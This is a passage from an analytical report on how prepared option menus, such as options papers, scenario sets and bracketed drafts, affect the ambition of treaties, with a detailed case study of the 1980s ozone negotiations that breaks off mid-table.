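# How prepared option menus shape the outcomes of international technology negotiations

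## What an option menu is and how treaty ambition is measured

An option menu is any set of alternatives that someone prepares in advance for treaty negotiators. Experts, secretariats (the permanent staffs of treaty bodies) and the diplomats who chair the talks have written menus for agreements on ozone-depleting chemicals, the seabed, greenhouse gases, plastics and autonomous weapons. Researchers are now writing them for agreements on advanced AI. Whether menus make treaties stronger or weaker is an open question. A menu can introduce governments to a demanding rule they had never considered. It can also offer a reluctant government a weak alternative to settle on, or give nearly two hundred delegations more wording to dispute in the time they have.

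Option menus come in four main forms:

- An **options paper** sets out policy choices in prose. The UN Environment Programme's secretariat issued one in 2023, before the second round of talks on a plastics treaty.
- A **scenario set** is a group of projected futures, each showing what would follow from a given policy or from none. The best-known examples are the emission pathways in the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific body on the subject.
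- A **design catalogue** lists the choices open to a treaty's drafters, such as scope, limits, institutions and exit, with alternatives for each. The United Nations has published handbooks of model clauses that do this for the closing articles of treaties, as Helfer recounts in *Flexibility in International Agreements*.
- A **draft with alternative clauses** prints rival wordings side by side. Allan and Chasek, in *Texts*, reproduce the temperature goal of the Paris climate agreement as it stood before the final round, with six competing versions in a row.

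Unlike an option menu, a single negotiating text is one draft without alternatives. A chair or mediator writes it and states then amend it, as they did at the law of the sea conference in the 1970s.

### From mandate to ratification

A negotiation begins with a mandate, a decision by an international body that talks should start. The mandate already narrows the choices. It determines much of the timetable, according to IUCN's *Legal process of treaty negotiations* (2023); for instance, governments set late 2024 as the target for a draft treaty in the resolution that launched the plastics talks. A mandate can also shape the treaty's contents. The UN Environment Programme's governing council called in 1997 for a treaty on persistent organic pollutants (toxic chemicals that linger in the environment), and its decision listed elements that the treaty should include (Kulovesi, Recio and colleagues,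 *Multilateral Environmental Agreements Negotiator's Handbook*, 2024). The handbook covers the treaty process from when a problem is first raised to ratification and names the document that each phase produces.

Preparatory work comes next, though some of it often precedes the mandate. Scientists and agency experts define the problem, agree on a vocabulary for it and use scenario sets to project its course. Once states have set up a negotiating committee, it uses its first meeting to settle the rules of procedure, elect a chair and decide what the secretariat will do.

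The secretariat then compiles the views of governments and may write or commission papers with a range of policy options. These papers have no official status, but governments care a good deal about their contents. At the sixth session of the talks on persistent organic pollutants, delegations disagreed over what the secretariat should prepare on compliance for the next session. Some wanted a draft model of a compliance mechanism, some wanted a synthesis of governments' comments, and others wanted only a compilation of those comments.

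The first full draft that a chair or secretariat issues to start negotiation on wording is often called a zero draft. Who writes the first text varies. For the pollutants treaty, the committee asked the secretariat to write it. For the Biosafety Protocol, which covers trade in genetically modified organisms, the secretariat drafted the less controversial provisions, governments submitted wording for the rest, and the chair turned the submissions into a text that Kulovesi and colleagues call "very cluttered". The written proposals for the Kyoto Protocol on climate ran to more than 430 pages, according to Depledge's *The Organization of Global Negotiations* (2005), and the protocol itself is 25 pages long.

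As delegates work through a draft, it becomes a bracketed text, in which square brackets mark wording they have not yet agreed on, often with rival versions side by side. A single state can ask for brackets. Brackets may mean that a state objects to the wording, or only that nobody has discussed it. A 2012 draft of the Minamata Convention on mercury regulated imports of mercury "[or mercury compounds]", which left open whether the article would cover compounds as well as mercury itself.

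In the final session, small groups trade concessions across articles, and the chair may write a compromise to replace the accumulated alternatives. The chair of the biosafety talks did this on the fifth day of the sixth meeting, and the key provisions of the new text differed markedly from those in the draft that delegations had brought. States normally approve the result by consensus, which means that no state formally objects, and a diplomatic conference then adopts it.

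At ratification, each government decides whether to be bound by the treaty. Some options from the menu can remain at this stage, because the treaty itself may leave choices open. The default is the rule that applies to a state that makes no choice. Under an opt-in clause, a state is bound by the obligation only if it accepts it, while under an opt-out clause it is bound unless it declines.

### Depth, participation and compliance

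To judge whether a menu strengthened or weakened a treaty, this report measures the treaty's ambition, meaning how much it changes what states would otherwise do. Ambition depends on depth (how much the treaty demands of each state that joins), participation (which states join, and what share of the regulated activity they account for) and compliance (how far they do what they promised). Compliance relies on verification, the means of checking that other parties keep to the agreement.

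A stricter treaty can score lower on this measure than a milder one. Suppose Treaty A requires states that emit 40% of a pollutant to cut their emissions by half, while Treaty B requires states that emit 95% to cut theirs by a quarter. If all parties comply and other states' emissions stay the same, A removes 0.40 × 0.50 = 20% of the world total and B removes 0.95 × 0.25 = 23.75%. Small changes in these assumptions would reverse the ranking.

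| | Treaty A | Treaty B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the pollutant covered | 40% | 95% |
| Cut required of each party | 50% | 25% |
| Share of world total removed, full compliance | 20% | 23.75% |
| The same, if B's parties deliver only four-fifths of their cut | 20% | 19% |
| Removed because of the treaty, if every state would have cut by 10% anyway | 16% | 14.25% |

The measure in the last row is the hardest to use in practice, because nobody can observe what states would have done without the treaty. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, define depth as the departure a treaty requires from what states would have done in its absence. They suggest estimating that baseline from conditions on the day of signature or from a projection of the earlier trend. Both estimates are crude, as they admit. If emissions were already falling,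 the first overstates a treaty's depth, and the second fails whenever something other than the treaty would have changed the trend.

"Ambitious" is also used more loosely. Hovi and Sprinz (2006), in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, point out that it can mean a large departure from the status quo in either direction, in which case a proposal to dismantle a treaty counts as ambitious. It can also mean more cooperation (more parties, more issues, stricter rules, more authority for international bodies). They choose the second meaning and concede that it often fails to rank real proposals, since one may cover more issues while another imposes tighter limits. A and B differ in the same way, and we can compare them only because we can add up the tonnes of pollutant each removes. An agreement on weapons or on AI may have no such quantity, so calling one text more ambitious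 than another involves a judgement about how to weigh breadth against strictness.

Negotiators also face a trade-off between depth and participation. Helfer observes that a government that wants a deep treaty can keep the membership small and like-minded, or it can draw in reluctant states with money, technical help or clauses that let them adjust their commitments or leave. Those clauses work like insurance, so states may accept deeper terms. But if leaving is too easy, governments will leave when compliance becomes inconvenient, and their partners will expect this and invest less in complying themselves. If leaving is too hard, some states will never join and others will break the rules when compliance becomes more burdensome. The ambition of a weak-looking option on a menu therefore depends on which states it brings in and what they do after joining.

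### The law of the least ambitious programme

The best-known reason to doubt that menus matter much is the political scientist Arild Underdal's law of the least ambitious programme. In a 1980 study of fisheries management in the north-east Atlantic, Underdal argued that where an arrangement needs the agreement of all significant parties, and they judge it purely on its own merits, collective action will go no further than "measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party". The law rests on the assumptions that decisions require unanimity or consensus, that governments choose by the consequences they expect, and that each government cares only about its own gains and losses.

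The acceptable range consists of the outcomes that every state whose consent is needed prefers to no agreement. If the most reluctant of those states prefers no agreement to a 30% cut, then a menu offering cuts of 30%, 50% and 70% adds three options that will fail.

Underdal allowed for exceptions from the start, since arguments, side-payments or pressure can move a reluctant government. In 1998 he limited the veto to pivotal states, those an agreement cannot do without. The Kyoto Protocol, for example, entered into force although the United States had repudiated it. Hovi and Sprinz go further, using a database of environmental regimes. Unanimity or consensus appears in 79% of its entries on how bodies decide in practice but in only 47% of those on formal rules, which suggests that the rules allow voting more often than diplomats use it.

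Unanimity can also protect a strong rule once it exists. In 1996 and 1997 Britain proposed curbing the powers of the European Court of Justice. The change needed the consent of every member state and failed, so the existing arrangement, which was more ambitious than the proposal, stayed in place. A requirement for a large majority can have the same effect. Under CITES, the convention on trade in endangered species, banning trade in a species and lifting the ban each take two-thirds of the votes, so a little over a third can keep a ban in place. The order in which states vote on proposals also affects the outcome.

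None of this refutes Underdal's law for most new treaties, where no rule exists yet and the talks run by consensus. Even there, the reluctant state's position is less fixed than the law implies. In the 1980s, the European Community negotiated limits on pollution from large combustion plants under unanimity. Britain was the least ambitious member, but it gave way after other governments compensated its allies and left it isolated. The law is most useful as a baseline for where talks will settle if preferences are fixed and the issue is negotiated separately from others. A menu can affect the outcome when one of those conditions fails.

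### High compliance and shallow demands

A natural way to test a treaty's strength is to check whether states obeyed it. In the early 1990s, scholars including Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes, Ronald Mitchell and Oran Young did this and found that states mostly comply, with little enforcement, and that lapses usually stem from ambiguous wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances.

Downs and colleagues answered with a story about school orchestras. A school board member attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut its rehearsals by 75%. She hears equally few wrong notes in both and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks the possibility that the orchestras with less rehearsal have switched to easier pieces. States also choose which rules to negotiate, and they rarely spend years on rules that they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may show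 only that the rules required little.

In a simple model of tariff cuts, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each is tempted to cheat on any agreed reduction. As the cut gets deeper, the gain from cheating grows faster than the gain from cooperating, so deeper treaties need longer retaliation to deter cheating. With the numbers Downs and colleagues assume, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% reduction, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut above about 37%.

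Some of their evidence comes from arms control. The 1972 interim agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union froze launchers for intercontinental missiles at roughly the number each side already had or was building. The 1979 SALT II treaty left room for total nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Governments could honour such terms without changing their plans much. In trade, by contrast, where commitments did become deeper, states strengthened enforcement at the same time, most visibly by creating the World Trade Organization.

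Downs and colleagues discuss cases that fit this view poorly. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles eliminated a whole category of weapons in Europe, and the START treaty cut strategic warheads by about 40%, both without provisions for enforcement. They reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so the cuts may have been less of a change than they look. That is plausible, but a sceptic can say the same of almost any deep treaty that states obey, by supposing that they had already changed course. The argument is strongest as a warning about measurement. We can learn little about a treaty's ambition from its compliance rate or number of signatures until someone has estimated what states would have done without it.

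A treaty's depth can also differ between its parties. Nzelibe (2018), in *The Breakdown of International Treaties*, gives the example of agreements that protect foreign investors from expropriation without compensation. The United States Constitution already forbids such takings, so on that point the treaties require almost no change from the United States but a great deal from the countries that receive its investment. Nzelibe finds that investment treaties often passed easily through legislatures and later faced a series of withdrawals and renegotiations, while trade agreements that had provoked bitter domestic fights lasted. This contrast suggests that easy adoption is a poor sign of a treaty's strength, though it does not prove that conflict makes treaties durable, because trade and investment differ in many other respects.

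### Why cause is hard to establish

It is hard to tell what a menu contributed to a treaty, because governments choose which papers to commission, much as they choose which treaties to sign. States that want a strong treaty also commission strong options, so an ambitious menu can precede an ambitious treaty without having influenced it. For example, the governments that asked for a draft compliance mechanism in the pollutants talks presumably wanted such a mechanism already. If the talks had produced a strong one, the paper would have looked influential even if it had changed nobody's mind.

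The difficulty of the problem also makes it hard to tell how much a menu helped. Miles and colleagues (2002), as summarised in *Intergovernmental institutions*, call environmental problems "benign" or "malign" according to how easy or hard states' interests and power make them to solve. A technical panel that serves talks on a benign problem will tend to have a good record. There are also few cases to study, perhaps a few dozen large, well-documented negotiations, and none took place both with and without a menu. Any study that starts from finished treaties also misses the talks that collapsed.

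Experiments deal with the selection problem directly by randomly assigning participants different menus, so researchers can attribute a systematic difference in choices to the menu. This can establish that a mechanism exists and the direction of its effect. It cannot show how large the effect is among diplomats, who follow instructions from their capitals on objectives and red lines and answer to those capitals afterwards.

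Researchers can study real commitments by comparing clauses across many treaties. Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau, cited by Helfer, found a withdrawal clause in 60% of a random sample of 142 treaties from the UN's official series. Almost all the human rights agreements had one, but more than half of the security agreements did not. Such data can show which design choices occur together and whether treaties with a given clause have more members, but not whether the clause attracted the members or the expected members shaped the clause. Most treaties in the sample were bilateral, which limits what can be learned from them about talks among nearly two hundred states. The text of a finished treaty also omits the options its drafters discarded.

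Researchers have to look in the drafts to find the discarded options. By comparing governments' submissions, successive drafts and the final text, they can see when an alternative entered, how its wording changed and when it disappeared. Allan and Chasek recommend this method but acknowledge its gaps. Drafts now seldom record which state proposed which words. Many circulate only by email or on a conference intranet, and some later disappear from official websites, so researchers often have the first and last versions but little in between. Matching language is weak evidence of influence, because a campaign group and a government may have favoured the same phrase independently. Allan and Chasek therefore advise checking drafts against interviews and observation in the room. An option that disappears between two versions may have failed on its merits, or a minister may have traded it for a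 concession in another article.

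## How a menu can change what states agree

Drafts and submissions record when an option appeared and when it vanished. To infer from them that a menu mattered, we need some idea of how it could have affected the outcome. A menu can change what states want. For example, a government may learn from it that a substitute chemical is cheaper than it feared, or that doing nothing will cause more damage than it expected. Even if a menu doesn't change what governments want, it can affect which of several mutually acceptable treaties they settle on. It can also increase or reduce the meeting time, staff and patience needed to reach any agreement at all.

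A small example helps distinguish these three channels. Five states are negotiating the stringency of a treaty, measured by a single number, with 0 meaning no treaty. Their ideal stringencies are 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and each state is named after its ideal, from State 2 to State 10. A state accepts any text at least as close to its ideal as 0 is, so the most it will accept is twice its ideal. That limit is 4 for State 2 and 8 for State 4. Under consensus, State 2 can block anything above 4. If four of the five votes are enough, the others can outvote State 2, and the highest stringency that can pass is 8, State 4's limit.

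### Changing what states want

Suppose engineers add a cheaper way of cutting pollution to the menu, and State 2's ideal rises from 2 to 3. Its limit then rises to 6, which raises the consensus ceiling from 4 to 6. Where four votes suffice, the option does not change the outcome, because State 4's limit still sets the ceiling. Persuading the keenest state to want even more would have no effect under either rule.

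| | Ceiling under consensus | Ceiling with four votes of five |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 8 |
| State 2's ideal rises to 3 | 6 | 8 |
| State 10's ideal rises to 12 | 4 | 8 |
| No treaty comes to look as bad as a text at −1 | 5 | 9 |
| A weak agreement at 1 is already in force | 3 | 7 |

The last two rows change the fallback, which is what states are left with if the talks fail. A scenario set that shows severe damage without a treaty makes the fallback look worse, so governments will accept more to avoid it. A modest interim agreement makes the fallback look better, which gives governments less reason to accept more. If one were already in force at 2, State 2 would have what it wanted and could veto every later increase.

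### Who writes the proposal

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) linked the fallback to the outcome in a model of local budget votes. In many American school districts, officials propose a budget and residents can only approve or reject it. If anyone could propose a rival budget, majority voting would lead to the median voter's favoured level, which beats any other in a head-to-head vote. When only officials can propose a budget, voters must choose between that budget and the fallback. Officials who want the largest possible budget and know the voters' preferences will ask for the most that half of the voters will accept.

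If the five states in the example decide by simple majority, open competition between proposals would lead to 6. A proposer with a monopoly could get as much as 12, because States 6, 8 and 10 would all accept 12 over nothing.

Romer and Rosenthal proved that, when the fallback lies below the median voter's ideal, a lower fallback never reduces what the proposer can get and often increases it. A large majority of voters may therefore be better off if the district can levy some tax without asking them. If rejection means no taxes, it also means no money for schools, and officials can use that threat to win approval for a very large budget. A rule change in Oregon later provided a test. Before 1987 the fallback for the state's school districts was often zero or very low, and from 1987 to 1990 it was at least the previous year's spending. In *The twilight of the setter*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal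 found that the new rule sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

In the model, adding a weak option can also do harm. Under consensus, a lone text at 3 passes in the five-state example, since State 2 is one point from its ideal with the treaty and two points from it without. If an alternative at 2 is added, State 2 can refuse 3 and hold out for 2, knowing that every other state prefers 2 to nothing. It may not succeed, because the other four can insist on 3, which State 2 prefers to no treaty. But State 2 now has a specific, already drafted text to hold out for, so the outcome can fall from 3 to 2 even though no state's preferences have changed.

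A treaty chair has much less control than an Oregon school board. Rosenthal (2012), in *The Setter Model*, wrote that the model "puts enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". In treaty talks, any delegation can usually propose an amendment, so State 2 can still propose the option at 2 if the chair leaves it out of the paper. Chairs also have to guess how far each government will go. A chair who wrongly thinks that State 2's limit is 5 and proposes 5 gets nothing, so chairs have a reason to make more modest proposals.

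The original model understates the proposer's power in one respect, though. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) let the proposer make a series of offers, each adapted to what earlier votes have left in place. The proposer then gets its favourite outcome whatever the initial fallback, even when voters look ahead. This result requires the possible policies to be varied enough that the proposer can always find another change that enough voters will support. The single scale in the example is too simple for that, because once five states have agreed on 3 by consensus, State 2 will block any increase. A chair has more options when a treaty covers several issues and the chair can pair a stricter limit with money for State 2.

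### Focal points

Under consensus, the five states have little reason to stop below 2, since all of them prefer 2 to anything lower. They disagree only about where to settle between 2 and 4. Every outcome in that range is at least as good as failure for every state, so each state's best demand depends on what it expects the others to hold out for.

The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people in this position tend to converge on whatever outcome stands out, which he called a focal point. He asked people to name heads or tails, with a prize if they matched a partner they could not talk to, and 36 out of 42 chose heads. He also asked people from the New Haven area where they would go to meet someone in New York with no prior arrangement, and most chose Grand Central Station.

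A menu can create a focal point even if no one makes a mistake. If a respected panel publishes 3 as its only number, each government has reason to expect the others to expect 3. A round percentage, a figure from an earlier treaty or the only text with finished wording can have the same effect.

Schelling's respondents did not care which side of the coin they named, whereas State 2 and State 10 care a great deal whether the answer is 2 or 4. In later experiments, Vincent Crawford, Uri Gneezy and Yuval Rottenstreich found that even small differences in what each player stood to gain could disrupt this kind of coordination. Focal points should therefore matter most for details on which governments have weak preferences, such as a base year, and least for how strict the limits are.

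### Anchoring

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates and offers to shift towards a number they have just seen. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman rigged a wheel of fortune to stop at 10 or 65. They asked participants whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number on the wheel, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. Those who had seen 10 guessed 25%, and those who had seen 65 guessed 45%.

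In *Anchoring, Information, Expertise, and Negotiation*, Orr and Guthrie combined 19 results from simulated negotiations and found a correlation of 0.497 between the opening figure and the final one. They take this to mean that each extra dollar in the opening offer raises the final price by about fifty cents, but that holds only if opening offers and final prices vary by similar amounts.

A much larger review, *The power and peril of first offers in negotiations* (Petrowsky, Boecker and colleagues, 2025), covers 90 studies and more than 16,000 participants. People who opened with an ambitious offer did 1.14 standard deviations better than people who opened with a moderate one. In IMD's *The start of the deal*, the researchers explain that this means the ambitious offer led to the better outcome about 75% of the time. After they corrected for journals' tendency to publish positive results,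 the difference between ambitious and moderate offers was no longer statistically significant, but the correlation between first offers and outcomes remained significant.

Two of their other findings matter for treaties. Across all the measures of agreement value, effects were smaller in negotiations over three or more issues (0.71 standard deviations) than over one issue (1.17), and most treaties cover far more than three. Ambitious offers also led to more breakdowns. In the review, that result rests on seven studies, all of single-issue negotiations. The researchers then replicated it in two experiments with 2,121 participants, one on a single issue and one on several, and traced the breakdowns to the other side's anger. Breakdowns may be more common in real talks. Max Bazerman of Harvard Business School warns that participants in experiments may want a deal more than real negotiators do,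 according to the Program on Negotiation's *When to Make the First Offer in Negotiations*.

Because of anchoring, the five states will probably settle nearer to 4 if the first draft says 4 than if it says 2. A draft that says 8 might also raise the result, or it might convince State 2 that the talks are a waste of time. An extreme opening can also make a later compromise look better by contrast. Orr and Guthrie describe an experiment in which students were more likely to accept a final offer of $12,000 to settle a dispute over a defective car if the seller had first offered $2,000 rather than $10,000. Similarly, a very weak first draft could make a mediocre final text look like a victory to the states that wanted more.

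Anchoring is hard to distinguish from ordinary learning. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, which reviews 2,601 results, found a large average effect, but a smaller one or none when the number was random or when participants had an incentive to be accurate. The numbers in an option menu are not random. If a scientific panel lists a 50% cut first, a delegate may reasonably conclude that experts think 50% is feasible, in which case the menu has changed what the delegate wants.

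### The compromise effect

People are often more likely to choose an option when it lies between two others. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky, in *Choice in Context* (1992), asked one group to choose between a camera at $170 and a better one at $240, and the group split evenly. A second group could also choose an even better camera at $470. In that group, 22% chose the cheapest camera, 57% the middle one and 21% the most expensive. Among people who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, the share who chose the $240 model was 50% in the first group and 72% in the second.

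This breaks a basic assumption of rational choice, that the relative attractiveness of two options should not depend on what else is available (van Aaken, 2014, *Behavioral International Law and Economics*). One common explanation is that the middle option is easy to justify to other people. Another is that buyers who know little about cameras may infer what a normal camera costs from the range on display.

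In the five-state example, a menu of 2 and 3 has no middle. Adding 4 makes 3 the compromise, while adding 1 makes 2 the compromise. Each side therefore has an incentive to add options at its own end, and their efforts may cancel out. The camera buyers chose alone and nobody could veto their choice, whereas a delegation can favour an option for being in the middle only as far as its instructions allow. But the need to justify a decision may be as strong in diplomacy as in a shop, since delegates have to defend the result at home and "we met them halfway" is an easy defence.

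### The cost of reaching agreement

A text can lie within the acceptable range and still fail because a state expects to lose more by finishing the talks than it would gain from the treaty. A treaty at 3 is worth one point to State 2 compared with no treaty. If State 2 expects to lose more than that in staff, travel and neglected business over the remaining sessions, it will do better to let the talks lapse. Each point it expects to lose lowers the highest text it will accept by one point.

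Long menus can quickly add to the work of negotiating. A draft with three versions of each of ten articles contains 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible treaties. Nobody compares them all, but the articles affect one another. A government often cannot decide how strict a limit to accept until the wording on money, exit and verification is settled. This is hardest for small delegations, which cannot attend several drafting groups at once. A government that wants no treaty can keep adding alternatives until time runs out.

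Menus can also save work, because shared definitions and ready-made clauses spare delegates from writing everything themselves. A list of alternatives can reveal trades. For example, if State 2 cares most about the wording on finance and State 10 about the limit, each can give way on the article that matters less to it. Whether a menu saves work overall probably depends on timing. Alternatives help while governments are still working out what they want, but they add work when a committee has only a week left to agree on one text.

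### Evidence from professionals and politicians

Most participants in these experiments were students or other people with no professional experience of negotiation. Only two groups in the negotiations that Orr and Guthrie reviewed had relevant experience. The correlation between anchor and outcome was 0.78 for 29 mid-level managers and 0.39 for 60 car mechanics and dealers. The overall average was between the two. Orr and Guthrie conclude that there is only some support for the idea that experience protects people from anchoring.

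Other studies of professionals have also had mixed results. Auditors who were first asked whether management fraud occurred in more than 10 of every 1,000 companies estimated 16.5 cases per 1,000. Others, who first considered a figure of 200, estimated 43.1. A study of insurers found no significant effect on the settlements they proposed. *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, by Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, combined experiments on numerical decisions in law and found an average effect of 0.58 standard deviations in studies with a control group. It also found preliminary signs that legal expertise affects the result.

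In *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2018), Lior Sheffer, Peter Loewen and colleagues used decision tasks to test serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel for related biases. The politicians stuck to policies labelled as the status quo more than ordinary citizens did, and the wording of a choice strongly affected the risks they would take. This is good evidence that political experience does not remove the effects of presentation, though the politicians answered alone and without staff.

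An experiment on experienced negotiators suggests that the agenda-setter model may overstate how far a proposer can shift the outcome. For *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining* (2014), Brad LeVeck, Alex Hughes and colleagues recruited 102 policy and business leaders with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or policy strategy. The leaders played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. The leaders were more likely than students or the general public to reject low offers. In the five-state example, a text at 4 leaves State 2 no better off than no treaty, and a text at 3.9 leaves it barely better off. If real delegates reject such offers as unfair, the highest text that can win consensus in practice is well below 4.

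None of these experiments gave working diplomats a treaty menu and let them consult their governments. Student results may still be informative. Van Aaken notes an experiment by Emilie Hafner-Burton and colleagues on preferences about international agreements, in which students and a smaller group of real decision-makers produced similar results.

### Do governments see through presentation?

Rational-choice theorists object that we can learn little about states from individual psychology. A well-staffed foreign ministry works out the consequences of each option, officials in other departments check the analysis, and the resulting instructions bind its delegates. Such a government values a text at 3 the same whether it comes first, last or in the middle. Individual errors may also cancel out within a large organisation. Economists in the tradition of Milton Friedman add that we should judge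 a model by its predictions, even if its assumption of rationality is unrealistic. Van Aaken thinks we should take this defence seriously.

Broude (2015), in *Behavioral International Law*, answers that rational-choice theorists also treat the state as a person, but one who never makes mistakes. They need to explain how fallible people form an infallible state. Competition might explain it, since it drives badly run firms out of business, but states hardly ever go out of business. Newfoundland, which lost its self-government in 1934 because of its debts, is a rare exception. Broude notes that even among firms, competition rewards some that misjudge their prospects. Internal procedures might also explain it, but we do not know whether they correct individual errors or pass them on.

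Neither side thinks that researchers can simply attribute individual biases to states. Broude insists that they have to demonstrate a bias in what states do. Van Aaken adds that delegates may behave differently from the people they represent. For instance, people tend to overvalue what they own, but agents bargaining over someone else's possessions do this less. Groups may also decide differently from individuals.

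Broude and van Aaken disagree about who bears the burden of proof. Broude suggests that it may fall on those who assume perfect rationality, because theirs is the stricter assumption, while van Aaken's short essay of the same title places it on the behavioural side. For option menus, van Aaken's position seems better, because rational governments already have good reasons to respond to a menu. They can learn from it about costs and harms, coordinate on a focal point, hold out for a weaker alternative or give up on talks that have become too expensive. Only the compromise effect and the part of anchoring that is not learning require them to make mistakes. The objection also assumes good staffing, which varies widely between delegations. A government with two delegates and no specialist on the subject may depend on the menu for most of what it knows about it.

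### Predictions for real negotiations

The behavioural and rational-choice accounts differ most clearly in their predictions about options that cannot pass. If the secretariat adds an option at 8 under a consensus rule, governments that are not swayed by presentation should ignore it unless it gives them new information. If anchoring or the compromise effect influences governments, the final text should move up towards 4. If the option mainly angers State 2, the talks should fail more often.

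The three channels should also leave different evidence in the record. When a menu changes what a government wants, its stated position should shift soon after the paper appears and before the final bargaining. Technical options should have the most effect when they make cuts cheaper for the most reluctant states. We can check this against the ozone negotiations. Scenario sets should have the most effect on governments that believe the projected harm will fall on them.

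When a menu only selects among outcomes that states find acceptable, the text should change but states' positions should not. If a chair replaces rival versions with one draft, as at the law of the sea conference, the predicted result is stronger than the weakest version, as long as reluctant states find it hard to reintroduce that version. If a weak alternative remains available until the end and any state can block agreement, as in the talks on autonomous weapons, the predicted outcome is close to that alternative.

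If negotiating over more options takes more work, drafts with more rival wordings should take longer to settle, and more of them should still have brackets when time runs out. The plastics and Paris talks both produced drafts with many rival wordings. However, a draft's length alone is weak evidence that it caused a delay, because governments that disagree more also write more alternatives, and the disagreement itself may have slowed the talks.

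## Ozone: control scenarios and technical options committees

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Industrial countries agreed in the protocol to halve their use of five chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams and as cleaning solvents. Less than three years later, governments agreed to end the use of CFCs altogether. Experts prepared option menus before both decisions. Many of their papers survive, so we can compare these options with what governments adopted.

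In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which provides for cooperation on the ozone layer but sets no limits on any chemical. Talks on a protocol to control CFCs had first stalled over two options. The Toronto Group, which included the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries, wanted a worldwide ban on CFCs in aerosols, while the European Community wanted a cap on production capacity. Each side was proposing roughly what it already did at home. Richard Benedick, the American diplomat who became the chief US negotiator, said the two blocs were telling each other, "I've done this to protect the ozone layer, why don't you do the same?" His remarks are printed in the UN Environment Programme (UNEP)'s *Report of the Second Part of the Workshop* (1986). UNEP responded to the deadlock with a workshop in two parts, at which experts would study the options without negotiating.

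### Rome and Leesburg, 1986

The first part, held in Rome in May, was meant to establish the facts but only partly did so. UNEP had sent out more than 170 requests for data on CFCs and received 18 replies, according to its *Report of the First Part of the Workshop* (1986). The experts also disagreed about how fast CFC use would grow. Michael Gibbs, an American consultant, proposed that everyone test control strategies against three annual growth rates for CFC-11 and CFC-12, the two main compounds: 1.2%, 2.5% and 3.8%. Over the 65 years to 2050, output would roughly double at the lowest rate, grow fivefold at the middle one and elevenfold at the highest.

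Donald Strobach of DuPont, the American chemical company that was the world's largest CFC producer, warned that specific projections would gain special status if they came from a UNEP workshop. Fiona McConnell of the British government also thought it unwise to present any percentage as a consensus. They evidently expected a published number to become a focal point. The workshop settled on a growth range of 0 to 5%, which covers outcomes from no growth to a 24-fold increase.

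Before they left Rome, the organisers drew up a list of nine possible strategies for the second part. These ranged from only reviewing the science periodically to limiting production or use, banning particular products and charging fees on production. The organisers asked contributors to judge the strategies on effectiveness, cost, fairness, flexibility and ease of administration, without taking a position.

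Many contributors took one anyway when they met in Leesburg, Virginia, that September. The paper most damaging to the existing proposals came from Irving Mintzer of the World Resources Institute, an environmental research group. Mintzer estimated how much ozone-depleting chlorine from CFCs each strategy would eventually put into the atmosphere. With no controls and 1% annual growth, the level in 2075 would be about 14 parts per billion. Controls on particular uses, including an aerosol ban, would bring it to between 12 and 14, because the market could shift CFCs to other products. Capping production at existing capacity would bring it to about 11, and capping it at actual 1984 output would bring it to about 7. Mintzer concluded that neither bloc's proposal was adequate.

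Other papers added stronger options. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American campaign group, proposed an 80% cut within five years and a complete phase-out within ten. Canadian officials proposed a global emission limit, which governments would divide among countries by population and national income and review every three to five years. They intended this to bridge the two blocs by letting each country choose how to stay within its share. John Hoffman of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) calculated that merely holding CFC concentrations at their current level would require an 85% cut in emissions.

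Analysts could make an option look better or worse through their assumptions. Stephen Seidel of the EPA estimated that the European cap, applied worldwide, would lead to a 7% loss of ozone by 2050. He allowed every country 1.77 kg of CFCs per person, the level the cap permitted in Europe, on the grounds that anything less would be unfair to poorer countries. World consumption was then about 0.2 kg per person, so this version of the cap left room for a ninefold increase. A panel of CFC manufacturers ran a model in which emissions doubled from their 1984 level and found a loss of only 3.5%.

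Benedick chaired the meeting and closed it with a list of points on which the participants seemed to agree, including that the risks justified some controls. He also took up many experts' suggestion of an interim protocol with an early review. That option suited governments that doubted the science, because they could accept a limit without treating it as final.

### The model comparison of April 1987

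When negotiations resumed in December 1986, the United States proposed a freeze followed by cuts of up to 95%. At the second session, in February 1987, its delegation circulated an analysis of how different controls would affect ozone. The analysis came from a single simplified model, and other governments could not tell how much to trust it. UNEP therefore asked scientists to run a standard set of strategies through five models. The scientists met in Würzburg, West Germany, on 9 and 10 April, less than three weeks before the third session.

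UNEP's *Ad Hoc Scientific Meeting to Compare Model Generated Assessments of Ozone Layer* (1987) reports that UNEP chose the options in consultation with Winfried Lang, the Austrian chair of the negotiating group, working from Lang's draft article on controls. The EPA then turned the options into emission scenarios. The table lists seven of the nine cases, leaving out two that only varied the growth of methane, a gas that partly offsets the effect of chlorine. Its last column uses the EPA's figures to compare emissions of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 2050 with those of 1985.

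| Case | Control on developed countries | Chemicals covered | Compliance by developed countries | CFC-11 and CFC-12 emissions in 2050 (1985 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Freeze at 1986 level | CFC-11, CFC-12 | 80% | 3.1 |
| 3 | Freeze at 1986 level | CFC-11, CFC-12 | 100% | 2.6 |
| 4 | Freeze at 1986 level | The same and CFC-113 | 80% | 3.1 |
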